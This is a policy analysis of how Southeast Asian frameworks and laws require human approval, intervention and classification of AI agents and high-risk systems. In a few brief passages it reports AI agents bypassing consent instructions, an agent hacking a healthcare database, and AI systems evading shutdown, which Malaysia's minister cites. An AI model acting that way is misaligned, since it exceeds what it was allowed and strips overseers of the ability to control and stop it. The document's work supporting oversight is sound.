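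The table has no row for irreversibility because IMDA's guidance on it is inconsistent. The guidance lists payments among irreversible actions without setting a minimum amount, so a person would have to review all 400. Yet its third level of involvement allows an agent to make payments below a set amount without approval. Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information takes the stricter position, writing in a parliamentary reply of 6 May that organisations should not allow high-stakes or irreversible actions without human review (MDDI, 2026).

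The company can reduce the conflict by making small payments reversible for a few hours. Under this form of human-over-the-loop supervision, the agent could queue the payments until five o'clock so that a supervisor can review the list and cancel any that seem wrong.

The company also needs to limit what can go wrong below the threshold. If the 355 payments without individual approval average S$600, they total S$213,000 a day. A daily cap of S$250,000 would stop a malfunctioning agent from paying out much more. The S$5,000 threshold should apply to each supplier's weekly total, because otherwise five payments of S$4,000 could settle a S$20,000 invoice without review.

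Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data privacy company, sets limits in advance for its payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the human resources director authorises which employee records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims and a ceiling on the total transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against this authorisation and blocks anything outside it. The director approves the limits but not each salary, so a mistake within them, such as underpaying one employee, could still get through.

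### What changed in May 2026

IMDA revised the framework after feedback from more than 60 companies. It kept the four levels and the four triggers almost unchanged and added more on whether approval works in practice. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) also highlights new material on third-party agents and on systems of several agents working together.

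Version 1.0 told deployers to audit human oversight regularly but offered no measures. Version 1.5 suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. A low rejection rate may mean people approve without looking, but it may also mean the agent makes few mistakes. If 2 per cent of the distributor's 45 daily requests were wrong, a careful reviewer would reject about 18 in a month of 20 working days, so a month with no rejections would be alarming. To estimate the error rate, the company needs to check a sample of payments separately.

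In the new edition, IMDA also advises denying an action by default if supervisors are unreachable or if the agent attempts a new kind of action that no approval policy covers. The loan system does the opposite, sending out a refusal unless an officer objects in time. Denying by default may leave suppliers waiting for their money when an approver is ill, which is another reason to appoint a deputy.

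IMDA is now more explicit about building approval into the system itself. Its case study of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant agent, warns that an agent may bypass or "forget" a written instruction to seek consent. Before deployment, staff should attempt forbidden actions to confirm that the restrictions work. Deployers should also define which changes trigger a new review. A model update or an increase in autonomy may require a full review because the existing checkpoints may no longer be suitable.

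### Checkpoints in practice

Dayos, a Singapore automation company, uses an agent for its internal IT requests. The company scored each type of request on severity, reversibility and the feasibility of human review. About 60 per cent of requests, including password resets and access requests, need no engineer. The agent proposes a solution, the employee who made the request confirms it or objects, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30 per cent, such as failed connections between systems, the agent diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, but an engineer must approve it first. The agent does not handle the remaining 10 per cent, which include security changes and the release of new software into live use.

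Dayos's three tiers do not clearly separate access requests from permission changes. Dayos treats access requests as low-risk and fully reversible but keeps permission changes away from the agent altogether, even though granting access often means changing a permission. Wrongly granted access may also not be fully reversible, because the company can withdraw the access but cannot take back information someone has already copied. The employee's confirmation offers little protection, because the employee wants the access.

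CodeBuddy, Tencent's coding agent, can read files without approval but needs consent to edit them, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or make network requests. Consent to edit lasts for one session, whereas consent to a shell command can be permanent for a project or command. This seems backwards, since a shell command can do more damage than an edit. Tencent partly compensates by monitoring for suspicious commands and requiring fresh approval when a command resembles a permitted one but does something riskier. CodeBuddy also explains complex commands and their side effects in plain language so that users know what they are approving.

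GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, relied more on limiting where agents could work. In October 2025 it gave two coding assistants only to its own employees, for use on systems that had lower levels of data access and were not critical infrastructure. It blocked the assistants from connecting to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking agents to other software. In the second phase, GovTech is extending access to developers in other agencies and later to contractors, and allowing connections to approved tools. Users may also choose a sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent can run some commands without constant requests for approval. The sandbox contains the damage from a bad command, which leaves people more time to review actions that affect other systems.

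The recruitment company X0PA has humans approve the shortlist and the final selection. This keeps hiring decisions with recruiters, but its AI agents also score and rank the candidates. A recruiter who reads only the top of the list never reviews the people at the bottom, so the approval step should include a sample of them.

These four accounts come from the organisations themselves, and none shows how often reviewers reject an agent's proposals. They are therefore better evidence of how to design a checkpoint than of how well people use it.

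### When the deployer chooses its own checkpoints

The main objection to the framework is that a deployer can set its checkpoints wherever it likes. IMDA sets no threshold amounts or mandatory list of actions that need approval, and it lets the organisation decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable. The distributor could raise its approval threshold from S$5,000 to S$50,000 without breaking any of the framework's rules. The company decides how much review is enough even though it saves money by reviewing less, and the people a mistake would harm have no say.

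Members of Singapore's Parliament have raised this issue several times. In May 2026, Sylvia Lim asked what would turn the framework into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors, and MDDI did not specify any condition. In July, Alex Yeo asked whether the ministry would require meaningful human oversight of fully automated decisions that materially affect people. MDDI (2026) answered that existing legislation already addresses many AI risks. For example, employers that use AI must still follow the fair employment requirements of the upcoming Workplace Fairness Act. In August, Cai Yinzhou asked what standard of care applies to deployers of agents that act without human review. MDDI (2026) restated the principle of accountability and referred to its July reply.

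The ministry is right that agents remain subject to the law under a voluntary framework. MDDI (2025) had earlier cited the Personal Data Protection Act, the Broadcasting Act, and guidelines for healthcare, finance and legal services. An employer whose agent discriminates cannot defend itself by pointing to checkpoints it chose. But the ministry cites no general law that requires a person to approve an agent's action beforehand. Existing law can hold a deployer responsible for harm, but it gives much less assurance that anyone will prevent it. A rejected job applicant, for example, may have a remedy only after learning what happened and complaining.

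The case for waiting before writing checkpoints into law is reasonable. In July 2026 Teo said that the errors and risks of agents were "not completely well understood", according to Singapore Law Watch's *Privacy and Data Protection Law*. A statutory list written too early could require approvals that achieve little and miss the actions that cause harm. This argument is weaker for payments and permanent deletions, because people understood their dangers long before AI agents existed.

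The government's position may be shifting. After an OpenAI agent hacked an Australian healthcare database, officials said that existing rules apply but that they were reviewing how to strengthen them (Tan, 2026, *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*). In October, IMDA released a starter kit for testing whether agents stay within their permissions and whether safeguards work. AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026) describes a GovTech register of government agents and the officers responsible for them. It also describes a system that the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the financial regulator, is developing with banks and AI firms to verify an agent's identity and authority before a transaction. This system could stop an agent from exceeding its limits, but the agent could presumably still pay a false invoice for S$4,000 if the distributor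 had authorised it to pay that much.

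## Classifying a system and meeting the oversight duty in Vietnam

Singapore lets a company decide which of its agent's actions need approval, while Vietnam sets human oversight duties by statute. Law 134/2025/QH15 covers systems as varied as payment agents, credit software and surgical robots, and the duties depend on how the provider classifies the system. Nearly all the specific oversight duties are for high-risk systems. The Prime Minister's list of high-risk systems, issued in mid-2026, excludes many systems if a person approves their output.

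### A duty to keep intervention possible

Article 4(2) sets out the principle that people can intervene in all of a system's decisions and actions. The same article provides that AI "shall not replace human authority and responsibility", in VGP's translation. Both rules apply at every level of risk.

Being able to intervene is a weaker requirement than approving each output, so a human-over-the-loop system can comply. But the word "all" may make the duty more demanding. If the distributor's payments agent holds its payments until five o'clock, a supervisor can cancel any of them. If the agent pays as soon as it decides, the supervisor can stop the next payment but not the wrong one already sent. The power to halt the agent is enough on a lenient reading, but on a strict reading the distributor needs a delay or some way to recall the money. Article 4(2) supports either reading, so a deployer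 that can tolerate a delay should build one in.

### How the provider classifies a system

Two later instruments supply the detail. Decree 142/2026, which the government issued on 30 April 2026, sets out the procedure and took effect on 1 May. The Prime Minister's Decision 33/2026 lists the high-risk systems and took effect on 15 August.

The provider classifies its system before putting it into use. Nam Dương explains in *How are artificial intelligence systems classified?*, a legal column in the newspaper Lao Động, that the provider is legally responsible for the accuracy and truthfulness of the classification. Providers must classify a product built on a model, but not the model on its own. In *Update Decree 142/2026/ND-CP guiding the Artificial Intelligence Law in Vietnam*, the law firm Viet An Law warns start-ups that connecting their product to another company's model can change the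 product's risk level.

Article 6 of the Decree classifies a system as high-risk if it is on the Prime Minister's list. An unlisted system is medium-risk if it could confuse, influence or manipulate users who do not realise they are dealing with AI or AI-generated content. All other systems are low-risk.

Vietnam's medium tier therefore concerns deception, while ASEAN's concerns moderate harm. Irie, Nguyen and Oikawa, in *Key Highlights of the Decree Implementing the Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), call Vietnam's test broad and poorly defined. They suggest checking whether the system impersonates people, interacts directly with users or supplies content to the public. Credit software that never communicates with an applicant would probably do none of these things, so if it came off the high-risk list, it would become low risk rather than medium risk.

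The statute defines high-risk systems in general terms, as those that could cause significant harm to life, health, lawful rights or public interests. Under the Decree, however, a system is high-risk only if it is listed. Viet An Law's summary is less clear, because it also describes a system as high-risk if it meets any of the criteria in Article 8. These include the degree of automation, how far the system supports the final decision, people's capacity to supervise it, the sector and the number of people affected. These criteria make more sense as the government's reasons for listing a system, since Article 6 contains no other way for a system to become high-risk.

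The effect is largest in medicine, where both entries on the list concern surgical robots. The chest-pain software that might clear a patient having a heart attack is not high-risk in Vietnam, and neither is the emergency triage system that the Singapore company sold to a hospital in Hanoi. ASEAN's voluntary method is stricter here than Vietnam's binding AI law. The method gives the hospital good reason to have a doctor make each discharge decision, while the law requires only that somebody be able to intervene. The list also omits software that screens job applicants.

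Under Decision 33, a high-risk system must be capable of causing significant damage and must not fall under the exclusions in Article 8(2). The law firm Tilleke & Gibbins, in *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026), lists systems that may fall outside the high-risk or medium-risk rules, including internal tools, office support, technical editing, some back-end processing, and systems for games and the arts.

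The list's specific entry on credit should probably prevail, even though a bank could describe its credit software as internal and back-end because only its staff use it. If that description were enough for an exclusion, the entry would cover almost nothing. A provider that cannot determine the level of risk may ask the Ministry of Science and Technology for guidance, and this seems a good case for doing so.

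### Notifying the ministry

Providers of medium- and high-risk systems prepare a dossier and notify the ministry through a national online portal before use. According to Tilleke & Gibbins, the dossier describes the system, its purpose and setting, the people affected, the main input data and the risk management measures. Providers generally do not have to hand over source code, model parameters or raw training data. If the system uses personal data, an impact assessment prepared under data protection law can replace the dossier or form part of it.

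No official approves the classification. The portal generates an identification code and a confirmation automatically. The ministry also offers an electronic tool to help with classification, but VietQ's *Thiết lập cổng dữ liệu quốc gia, phát triển hệ sinh thái* (2026) reports that using the tool is optional and triggers no approval procedure.

An inspector may therefore be the first official to question a classification. The authorities inspect high-risk systems periodically, but check low-risk systems after incidents or complaints, or when they see a safety need. A provider that wrongly classifies its system as low-risk also removes it from periodic inspection.

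Tilleke & Gibbins wrote on 5 June 2026 that the portal still had not opened and that the government had announced no formal alternative. Yet according to Viet An Law, organisations whose systems were running before March had until 30 June to file a notice and a transition plan there. A provider that missed the deadline because the portal was unavailable should keep its dated dossier and any correspondence with the ministry.

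### Conformity assessment

A high-risk system also needs a conformity assessment before it goes into service and again after any significant change. The assessment checks that the system meets the requirements of Article 14, which include design for human oversight. For most listed systems, the provider may carry out the assessment itself or hire a recognised body. For some, an outside body must certify the system.

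*Vietnam's New AI Decree 142* (2026), by the law firm VCI Legal, sets out the sequence. The provider classifies the system and prepares technical documents, assesses the system or has it assessed, publishes the results on the portal, and monitors the system in use. It repeats the assessment if functions or data sources change significantly or if incidents occur. When the provider assesses its own product, publication is the main protection, because a hospital or journalist can at least see what the provider has vouched for.

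In May 2026, VCI Legal found it unclear which organisations were licensed to carry out assessments. This is inconvenient for providers that may assess their own systems, but it could prevent those that need a certificate from launching. Foreign providers that need a certificate must also have a commercial presence or an authorised representative in Vietnam. According to VietQ, where an existing assessment does not fully cover the risks specific to AI, the Decree requires the provider or deployer to add only what is missing. A surgical robot that has already passed a medical device assessment would presumably not have to repeat the whole assessment.

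### What the provider builds and the deployer maintains

Under Article 14, the provider designs a high-risk system for human oversight and the deployer keeps intervention possible. Article 15 of the Decree adds detail, which Nam Dương sets out in *How is the high-risk artificial intelligence system managed from May 2026?*

The provider must run a risk management system that covers data quality, identified risks and mechanisms for human monitoring and intervention "suitable to the level of risk". It must also tell the deployer what the system is for, under what conditions it is safe and what risks remain. The deployer must keep to those conditions, watch for deviations and maintain its own arrangements for supervising the system and intervening. If it detects a risk of serious damage, it must take the measures within its control and notify the provider and the authorities.

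With a surgical robot, the provider would build the control that lets a surgeon halt it, and the hospital would make sure that a surgeon who knows how to use the control is present. The hospital's role here is an inference from the rule's purpose. The Decree does not require the person who intervenes to have any particular training, nor does it specify how quickly intervention must work or how many systems one person may supervise.

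The statute recognises a third role, the user, who works directly with the system. Users of high-risk systems must follow operating procedures and must not make unauthorised interventions that alter the system's features. Pressing the stop button presumably doesn't alter those features, but changing an alarm threshold might. A nurse who is unsure which is allowed may hesitate to do either, so the hospital should put in writing who may stop the system, who may override an output and who may change a setting.

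### The ban on disabling or faking oversight

Article 7(4) prohibits anyone from obstructing, disabling or falsifying the human oversight, intervention and control mechanisms that the law provides for. The ban also covers systems that are not high-risk. For example, an engineer disables a mechanism by removing a confirmation step to clear a backlog, and a manager falsifies one by having a script enter the loan officer's approval.

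Workload is a harder case. Suppose a manager requires an officer to decide 300 applications in an eight-hour day, which leaves 96 seconds for each. The approval screen works and the signatures are genuine, but the officer cannot read the files in that time. One could argue that the quota obstructs oversight, but a court might want evidence of intent, or at least a rule on how much time a review needs. The law contains no such rule.

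### Counting the 46 systems

Decision 33 lists 46 types of system in six sectors, and 31 of them are in transport. Vietnam Briefing's *46 High-Risk AI Systems to Face Enhanced Regulatory Oversight in Vietnam* attributes transport's large share to the government's concern for public safety and critical infrastructure.

The law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners warns in *Vietnam identifies high-risk AI systems across six sectors* (2026) that a system must match a listed entry and also meet the specific conditions in the appendix to be high-risk. Those conditions address human approval. The government's online newspaper gives mostly the entries' names in *Danh mục hệ thống trí tuệ nhân tạo có rủi ro cao* (2026), so a reader could wrongly conclude that any system that automatically grants credit is high-risk.

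The table shows how many entries are in each category, based on the English translation in LuatVietnam's *Decision 33/2026/QD-TTg List of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The third column shows how many apply only if the system works without some form of human approval, confirmation, review or supervision.

| Sector | Entries | Apply only without a human check | Need outside certification |
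|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Ethnic affairs and religion | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Healthcare | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Banking | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Judicial proceedings | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Transport | 31 | 27 | 0 |
| Total | 46 | 33 | 6 |

Thirty-three of the 46 entries, or 72 per cent, no longer apply if the deployer adds the right human check. Two of the 33 are borderline. One concerns collision avoidance without pilot action, and the other concerns penalties for over-height structures near airports, imposed without an on-site inspection. Leaving them out gives 31 entries, or 67 per cent.

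Only six entries need outside certification. Four concern ethnic affairs and religion: final decisions on who receives benefits under ethnic policies, automatic suspension of benefits on suspicion of fraud, automatic distribution of public funds, and classification of people by ethnicity or belief for administrative measures. The other two are robots that treat a patient's body without a professional confirming each change of settings, and large-scale biometric identification in public interest civil cases. No transport system, including self-driving vehicles, needs a certificate under this law. Separate vehicle and aviation rules may explain that, but the distribution suggests that public safety was not the only concern.

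The required human check also varies widely. A system that cuts off someone's benefits stays off the list only if an independent verification step comes first. For a system that judges whether information about religion is valid, a later review by the competent authority is enough. Driverless vehicles near aircraft need direct supervision. The entry on aircraft refuelling covers systems that set the quantity and timing of refuelling without an engineer confirming the type of fuel. Read literally, this means a system stays off the list if an engineer confirms the fuel type, even if nobody checks the quantity.

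In a few cases, adding a person would be a mistake. A collision avoidance system may have only seconds to act, and a pilot who has to confirm the manoeuvre could use up that time. The provider of such a system should accept the high-risk label and show in the conformity assessment that the system is safe.

The 13 entries without this condition show that the government had another option. In ethnic affairs, software that makes the final decision on benefits needs an outside certificate. Software that only scores applications stays on the list if an authority bases its decision on the score and the score is not itself the published official result, but the provider may assess the software itself. The official's involvement therefore lightens the requirements without exempting the system from supervision. Similarly, automatic examination marking is high-risk whenever the marks are the official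 basis for assessing learners in the national education system, whether or not a teacher confirms them. This approach takes better account of automation bias, since a score can influence the person who makes the final decision.

### A loan officer's signature

The banking entry on credit goes the other way. It covers software that scores applicants and decides on loans, and it applies only if three conditions hold together:

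- The system makes the final decision to approve or reject the credit.
- The bank uses that decision directly to grant credit or pay out the loan, without independent approval by a credit officer.
- The loan reaches a threshold that the State Bank of Vietnam, the central bank, prescribes.

If any condition is not met, the system is not high-risk under this entry. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 applications a month for loans above the threshold, and its software favours 600 and rejects 400. The bank can arrange the work in several ways.

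| Arrangement | Does the credit entry apply? | Officers' time per month |
|---|---|---|
| Software approves and refuses alone | Yes | None |
| Officer signs each of the 600 approvals after one minute; software refuses alone | Apparently not | 10 hours |
| Officer spends 20 minutes on each of the 1,000 applications and decides | No | 333 hours |

The list does not forbid the first arrangement. The bank may let the software decide, provided that the system passes its conformity assessment and people can still intervene. The second and third arrangements have the same effect on the system's classification, but the second takes a little over one working day a month, while the third needs about two full-time officers.

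The second arrangement also leaves 400 people with a refusal that no officer has seen. The condition on officers refers to decisions used for granting credit or paying out loans, so it is better read as excluding refusals. That reading protects the bank from bad loans more than it protects applicants from wrongful refusals. A cautious bank could still read the entry as a whole and treat automatic refusals as covered, because the first condition mentions rejection.

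The threshold excludes small loans entirely. An app that lends small sums to 50,000 people a month can approve or refuse every loan without an officer, although its borrowers may depend on the money more than people who take out large loans. The entry does not specify whether a bank must add together several small loans to one customer.

The entry also creates a problem for the provider, which classifies the system but does not employ the officers. A company that sells the same software to ten banks cannot tell from the code whether it is high-risk, because that depends on what each bank's staff do. The company should state in its documents that the classification assumes independent approval by an officer. VietQ reports that the Decree requires a deployer to review the classification with the provider when the way it deploys the system creates new or higher risks, so a bank that later moves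 its officers to other work would have to request such a review.

Yet the Decree's detailed duties do not require the bank to keep the approval step. Article 15 requires deployers to respect the provider's conditions of use only for high-risk systems, so that duty no longer applies once the officer's approval has taken the software off the high-risk list. The provider should therefore make approval a term of the contract, with a right to see how the bank carries it out.

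### Real review or a nominal signature

One can defend the list as a reward for real review. Conformity assessments cost money, and a bank that keeps trained officers in charge of its loans arguably poses less risk and should face less regulation. An officer who merely copies the software's answer does not give the "independent approval" that the entry requires. A false classification exposes the provider to legal liability, and the ban on falsifying oversight may also cover sham approvals. On this view, the second arrangement in the table fails the test, and the bank has misclassified its system.

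The other reading is based on what an inspector could prove. Neither the list nor Article 15 defines independence. If an officer spends one minute on a file and agrees with the software, the record looks the same whether the officer exercised independent judgement on an easy case or none at all. Signing takes ten hours and the review takes 333, so a bank under pressure to cut costs has an obvious reason to choose the signature. Its system would then count as low-risk, with no conformity assessment and little chance of a routine inspection.

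The second reading describes the incentives better, at least until the authorities define independent approval. Banks lose money when borrowers default, so they have their own reason to check loans before approving them, but much less reason to review refusals.

The list comes closest to setting a standard of competence when it names a job. Decisions on whether an aircraft is fit to fly need a licensed aeronautical engineer, and a refused airport security card needs review by an assessment committee. Other entries refer to a credit officer, an air traffic controller or a competent person. These titles are stronger evidence that someone knows the trade than that they understand how the software fails. No entry requires a minimum time, access to the underlying data or protection for a reviewer who disagrees with the system.

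ASEAN's Guide and Singapore's framework for agents are more useful here. A bank could adopt ASEAN's condition that reviewers understand what drives an output and take time to assess it. It could also record what the officer examined for each loan and why they agreed. This record would help the bank show that the approval was independent. An officer too busy to write it was probably also too busy to review the loan.

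### The deadlines in 2027

Decision 33 gives listed systems that were already running on 15 August 2026 until 1 September 2027 to comply if they are in healthcare, education or finance, and until 1 March 2027 if they are in other sectors. LuatVietnam's translation says "before" these dates, so the last safe days are 31 August and 28 February 2027.

A listed system that goes into operation within six months after 15 August 2026 must comply before 1 March 2027, whatever its sector. A bank therefore has more than a year to bring credit software into compliance if the software went into operation on 14 August 2026, but only about six and a half months if it went into operation two days later.

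The rule for new systems is also hard to reconcile with Article 13 of the statute, which requires a high-risk system to pass its conformity assessment before it goes into service. A bank that launches credit software in December 2026 could argue that Decision 33 gives it until the end of February to finish the assessment. But Decision 33 is a Prime Minister's decision that implements the statute and ranks below it, so it is safer for the bank to complete the assessment before it uses the software for its first loan.

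## Preparing for the laws being drafted in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and the Philippines

Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and the Philippines have no general AI law in force, whereas a company in Vietnam can work from a statute, a list of high-risk systems and fixed deadlines. An AI system that a bank or hospital in these four countries buys today will probably still be running when some of the planned laws take effect, so the buyer has to decide how people will oversee it before knowing the rules.

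### Malaysia: important decisions stay open to human review

Malaysia's science ministry published its National Guidelines on AI Governance and Ethics in September 2024. Rahmat Lim & Partners (2026) describe them as non-binding. According to a summary of the guidelines by the consultancy Deloitte, AI should "enable human oversight, particularly in high-risk areas", such as healthcare and driverless vehicles.

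Malaysia's National AI Office issued a consultation paper on a binding AI Governance Bill on 10 July 2026 and took comments until 31 July. Its first principle covers human review, but two law firms word it differently. Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia public consultation on the AI Governance Bill* (2026) states that nobody may use AI in a way that "places important decisions entirely beyond human review", while Rahmat Lim & Partners writes that AI systems must not "remove important decisions from human review".

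The word "entirely" could matter a good deal. If software rejects a job applicant, but the applicant can ask a recruiter to reconsider, the decision is not entirely beyond human review. Without that word, a strict reader could object that the software decided alone and that most applicants will never ask for a review. Neither wording requires a person to approve each output.

The paper would prohibit systems that someone develops or deploys with intent to cause harm. Without that intent, a system is high-risk if it creates a risk of harm and low-risk if it presents no foreseeable material harm. The harms include death, bodily injury, unlawful loss of a fundamental liberty and breach of any written law. Read literally, "breach of any written law" makes the high-risk tier very broad, because even route-planning software could direct a lorry into a street closed to lorries. The factors for evaluating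 risk, such as likelihood, severity and reversibility, presumably exclude such software, but neither law firm reports a threshold.

In Malaysia, high-risk systems would need human oversight, risk assessment, documentation and monitoring. Access Partnership's *Malaysia's proposed AI Governance Bill* lists clinical care, welfare decisions and employment among the high-risk uses that the paper envisages. The chest-pain software and software that screens job applicants could therefore be high-risk in Malaysia, though neither is on Vietnam's list. Human approval would also have less effect on a system's classification than in Vietnam, where a credit officer's approval can take loan software off the list. Malaysia's tiers depend on the harm a system could cause, so approval would help only by making that harm less likely.

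Responsibility would have to remain with "identifiable persons" and could not pass to the AI system. The paper divides responsibility between developers and deployers according to what they control. Developers shape what a system can do, and deployers decide where and how it operates. A bank that buys a credit model and retrains it on its own customers' data would be both. Deployers may also control whether a system is suspended or withdrawn, so final authority would normally lie with them, but neither summary mentions a duty to name the person who holds that authority.

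A new Central AI Authority would investigate incidents and issue directions to reduce risk. The bill will have to specify whether the authority can direct a deployer to switch off a system. The authority could also delegate powers to existing sector regulators, so a hospital and a bank might answer to different bodies.

In July, Rahmat Lim & Partners expected Malaysia's government to table the AI governance bill in 2026. By 5 October the date had moved to early 2027, according to The Star's *Gobind* (2026). Drafting was still under way on 28 October. That day the digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, told Parliament that the government was aware of AI systems acting against human instructions and evading shutdown, as the US developer Anthropic had reported (Astro Awani, *RUU Tadbir Urus AI tangani risiko autonomi, penyalahgunaan identiti*). On 24 November he said the bill would introduce incident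 reporting, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official* (2026).

Gobind's concern about shutdown goes beyond human review. Stopping a system that resists shutdown requires a control it cannot reach, such as a separate account that can revoke its access. Anyone deploying AI agents in Malaysia should build that control even if the bill does not mention it.

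### Thailand: meaningful control and strict liability

Thailand also relies on voluntary guidance for now. *Governance Meets Reality* (Tanaset, 2026) reports that a national committee approved an AI Governance Guideline for Executives, and that the Electronic Transactions Development Agency (ETDA) published 12 tools for assessing ethical impact.

ETDA released a draft AI act on 2 July 2026 and consulted on it from 9 July to 14 August. The draft would require providers of high-risk AI to make their systems "subject to meaningful human control" and deployers to "assign capable oversight personnel", according to the English rendering in Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thailand Releases New Draft Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026). Deployers would also have to follow the provider's instructions and keep operational logs for at least six months.

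Neither phrase clearly requires a person to approve each output. A human-over-the-loop system could probably comply if the supervisor understands it and can stop it. But "capable" covers only a person's ability, so the deployer should also give the supervisor written authority to override the system. The regulator may later issue guidelines in 13 areas, including human oversight, and these could define "meaningful" more precisely.

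Under Thailand's draft bill, royal decrees would designate high-risk systems among those that affect national security, health, the environment, energy, telecommunications, transport or public utilities. Lending and employment are not on that list. National security is, whereas Malaysia and Vietnam exempt systems that serve only defence or security. Tun-atiruj (2026), in *Thailand draft AI bill blends EU-inspired framework with Thai regulatory approach*, notes that the draft leaves many key obligations to later decrees and guidance.

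The draft is unusually strict in imposing joint liability for damage regardless of intent or negligence. The only defences are force majeure, the victim's own conduct and compliance with an official order, so human approval is not a defence. If a doctor agrees with the chest-pain software and sends home a patient who dies, the hospital could not escape liability merely by proving that the doctor took care. This gives deployers a financial reason to want review that prevents harm.

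Liability rules determine who pays for damage, while attribution rules determine who is treated as having acted when an AI system does something. If the distributor's payments agent accepts an offer of 10,000 chairs that nobody wanted, an attribution rule determines whether the distributor has bought them. ETDA consulted on draft principles for Thailand's planned AI law in May and June 2025. According to The Thaiger's *Thailand plans AI legislation to boost adoption and governance*, these principles treated AI as a "human-controlled tool" and attributed its actions to people, with a possible exemption where the responsible person could not foresee its behaviour.

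Tilleke & Gibbins mention no general attribution rule in the 2026 draft, and the draft does not include unforeseeable behaviour among the defences to a claim for damage. The exemption therefore seems to have been dropped, at least for damage. Until the final text settles how the law would treat the chair order, the distributor should restrict what its agent can agree to and tell suppliers which orders need a person's confirmation.

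Accounts differ on who could suspend a system. Tanaset writes that ETDA itself could suspend a service or block a system. Tilleke & Gibbins describe a slower procedure: the regulator can order corrections, but needs ministerial approval and then a court order to suspend or recall a system. Their account is more detailed and probably more reliable. If it is right, only the provider or deployer could count on stopping a dangerous system the same day. Rajah & Tann Asia's *Thailand's Proposed AI Law* (2026) adds that the draft does not clearly designate a single regulator.

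Digital Policy Alert's timeline of the draft, *Organisational requirement in Principles of Artificial Intelligence Act*, ends with the close of the consultation on 14 August. ETDA has to revise the text before the Cabinet can approve it in principle and the legislative process begins. In July, Rajah & Tann Asia estimated that enactment and entry into force would take six to 24 months, which would put them between January 2027 and July 2028.

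The provisions on risk control and supervision would take effect 180 days after publication. If the government published the act on 1 March 2027, they would apply from 28 August. Most of that period could pass before a royal decree settled whether a deployer's system was high-risk.

### Indonesia: two regulations without final wording

Indonesia's communications minister issued Circular 9/2023 on AI ethics. Sianturi, Syahrasyid and Setiawan compare the circular and a 2025 guide for banks with the comprehensive rules they think Indonesia needs, and find a gap in accountability for algorithmic decisions.

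Two presidential regulations are meant to go further. One contains a national AI roadmap, which Fitrianggraeni and Putri date to 2026–2029, and the other concerns AI ethics. A January briefing from Indonesia's parliament (DPR RI, 2026) listed both as government priorities for the year. The ethics draft builds on the ministry's earlier principles, according to Makarim & Taira S.'s *Limiting the Unlimited* (2026). Nusantara Legal Partnership's *Indonesian Ethics On Artificial Intelligence* (2026) discusses a 27 January version of that draft.

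By August, Indonesian officials were promising more than ethical principles. Kurniawan (2026) reports in *Indonesia's AI rules to target risks from autonomous systems* that the framework will require human oversight and risk-based obligations for higher-risk applications. The oversight requirement could mean human-in-the-loop or human-over-the-loop, and it leaves open who would hold final authority.

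Kashyap (2026) notes in *If AI Rules Must Wait, Southeast Asia Should Set the Terms* that both regulations were awaiting signature in September. In late October he still counted Indonesia among the countries drafting their rules. A presidential regulation needs no vote in parliament, so it could take effect with much less warning than Malaysia's bill or Thailand's act.

Deployers may still not know what to build once the ethics regulation is signed, because the practical duties may appear only in its implementing rules. The ministry is preparing those rules, according to EngageMedia's *Usulan Perubahan dan atau Penambahan Kelompok Masyarakat Sipil untuk Pelaporan Insiden KA* (2026), a set of civil society proposals on incident reporting.

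### The Philippines: no settled definition of human control

Tupaz, Huesca and Bayongan (2026) write in *Where does the Philippines stand on AI regulation?* that AI already makes decisions about Filipinos in hiring, credit scoring, content moderation and public services. They describe the country's efforts to regulate AI as "scattered across agencies with overlapping mandates". ASEAN's voluntary guides provide the general advice on human involvement, and binding laws such as the country's 2012 data protection act also apply.

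A Philippine bill's definition of human control can change in committee, and pending bills lapse when the current Congress ends in mid-2028. It is also hard to predict which of the several agencies active in the field would enforce a new duty. Building a company's system around one bill's wording is therefore risky. ASEAN's three degrees of human involvement are a safer starting point because they do not depend on the Philippine Congress passing a bill.

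### Where the proposals agree

| | Must a person approve? | Must a person be able to stop the system? | Who is accountable? | Can a regulator suspend it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Not each output, but important decisions must stay open to human review | Probably for high-risk systems, as part of human oversight | Identifiable persons, according to their control | Unsettled; the authority could issue directions |
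| Thailand | No express duty; high-risk systems need "meaningful human control" | Probably, as part of that control | Strict, joint liability for damage | Yes, probably through a court |
| Indonesia | Unsettled; officials promise human oversight for higher-risk uses | Unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| Philippines | Unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled |

The legal scholar Han-Wei Liu found a similar pattern across Vietnam, Thailand, Malaysia and Singapore. According to the abstract in Solum (2026), *Liu on AI Governance in ASEAN*, the four countries agree on principles but diverge sharply on risk classification, institutions and liability. Deployers can therefore design for the principles now, but should be slower to spend money on anything that depends on how a system is classified.

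Two of the four laws have no settled wording, so no design is certain to satisfy them all, but some choices are safe under every proposal so far. Suppose a retailer uses software to screen 3,000 job applications a month across the four countries. The software recommends 600 applicants for interview and rejects 2,400.

If a recruiter decides every application and spends three minutes on each, the work takes 150 hours a month, nearly a full-time job. The retailer could instead let the software reject people and have a recruiter spend ten minutes on each request for review. If 5 per cent of rejected applicants ask for one, that takes 20 hours a month. The second arrangement probably keeps decisions from being "entirely" beyond human review, but it depends on applicants knowing that software rejected them, and it would be harder to defend under the other wording of Malaysia's principle.

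The retailer can hold every rejection for two days in a queue where recruiters can open and change it, and set the share they review separately for each country. It might review every rejection in Malaysia, where employment is a likely high-risk use, and a sample elsewhere until the rules are clearer. Raising the sample from 10 to 100 per cent would require more staff but no new software.

One manager in each country should have the power to stop the system in that country alone. If a Thai court suspends the software, the retailer can then switch to manual screening in Bangkok without halting recruitment in Manila. The recruiters need enough practice with manual screening to take over.

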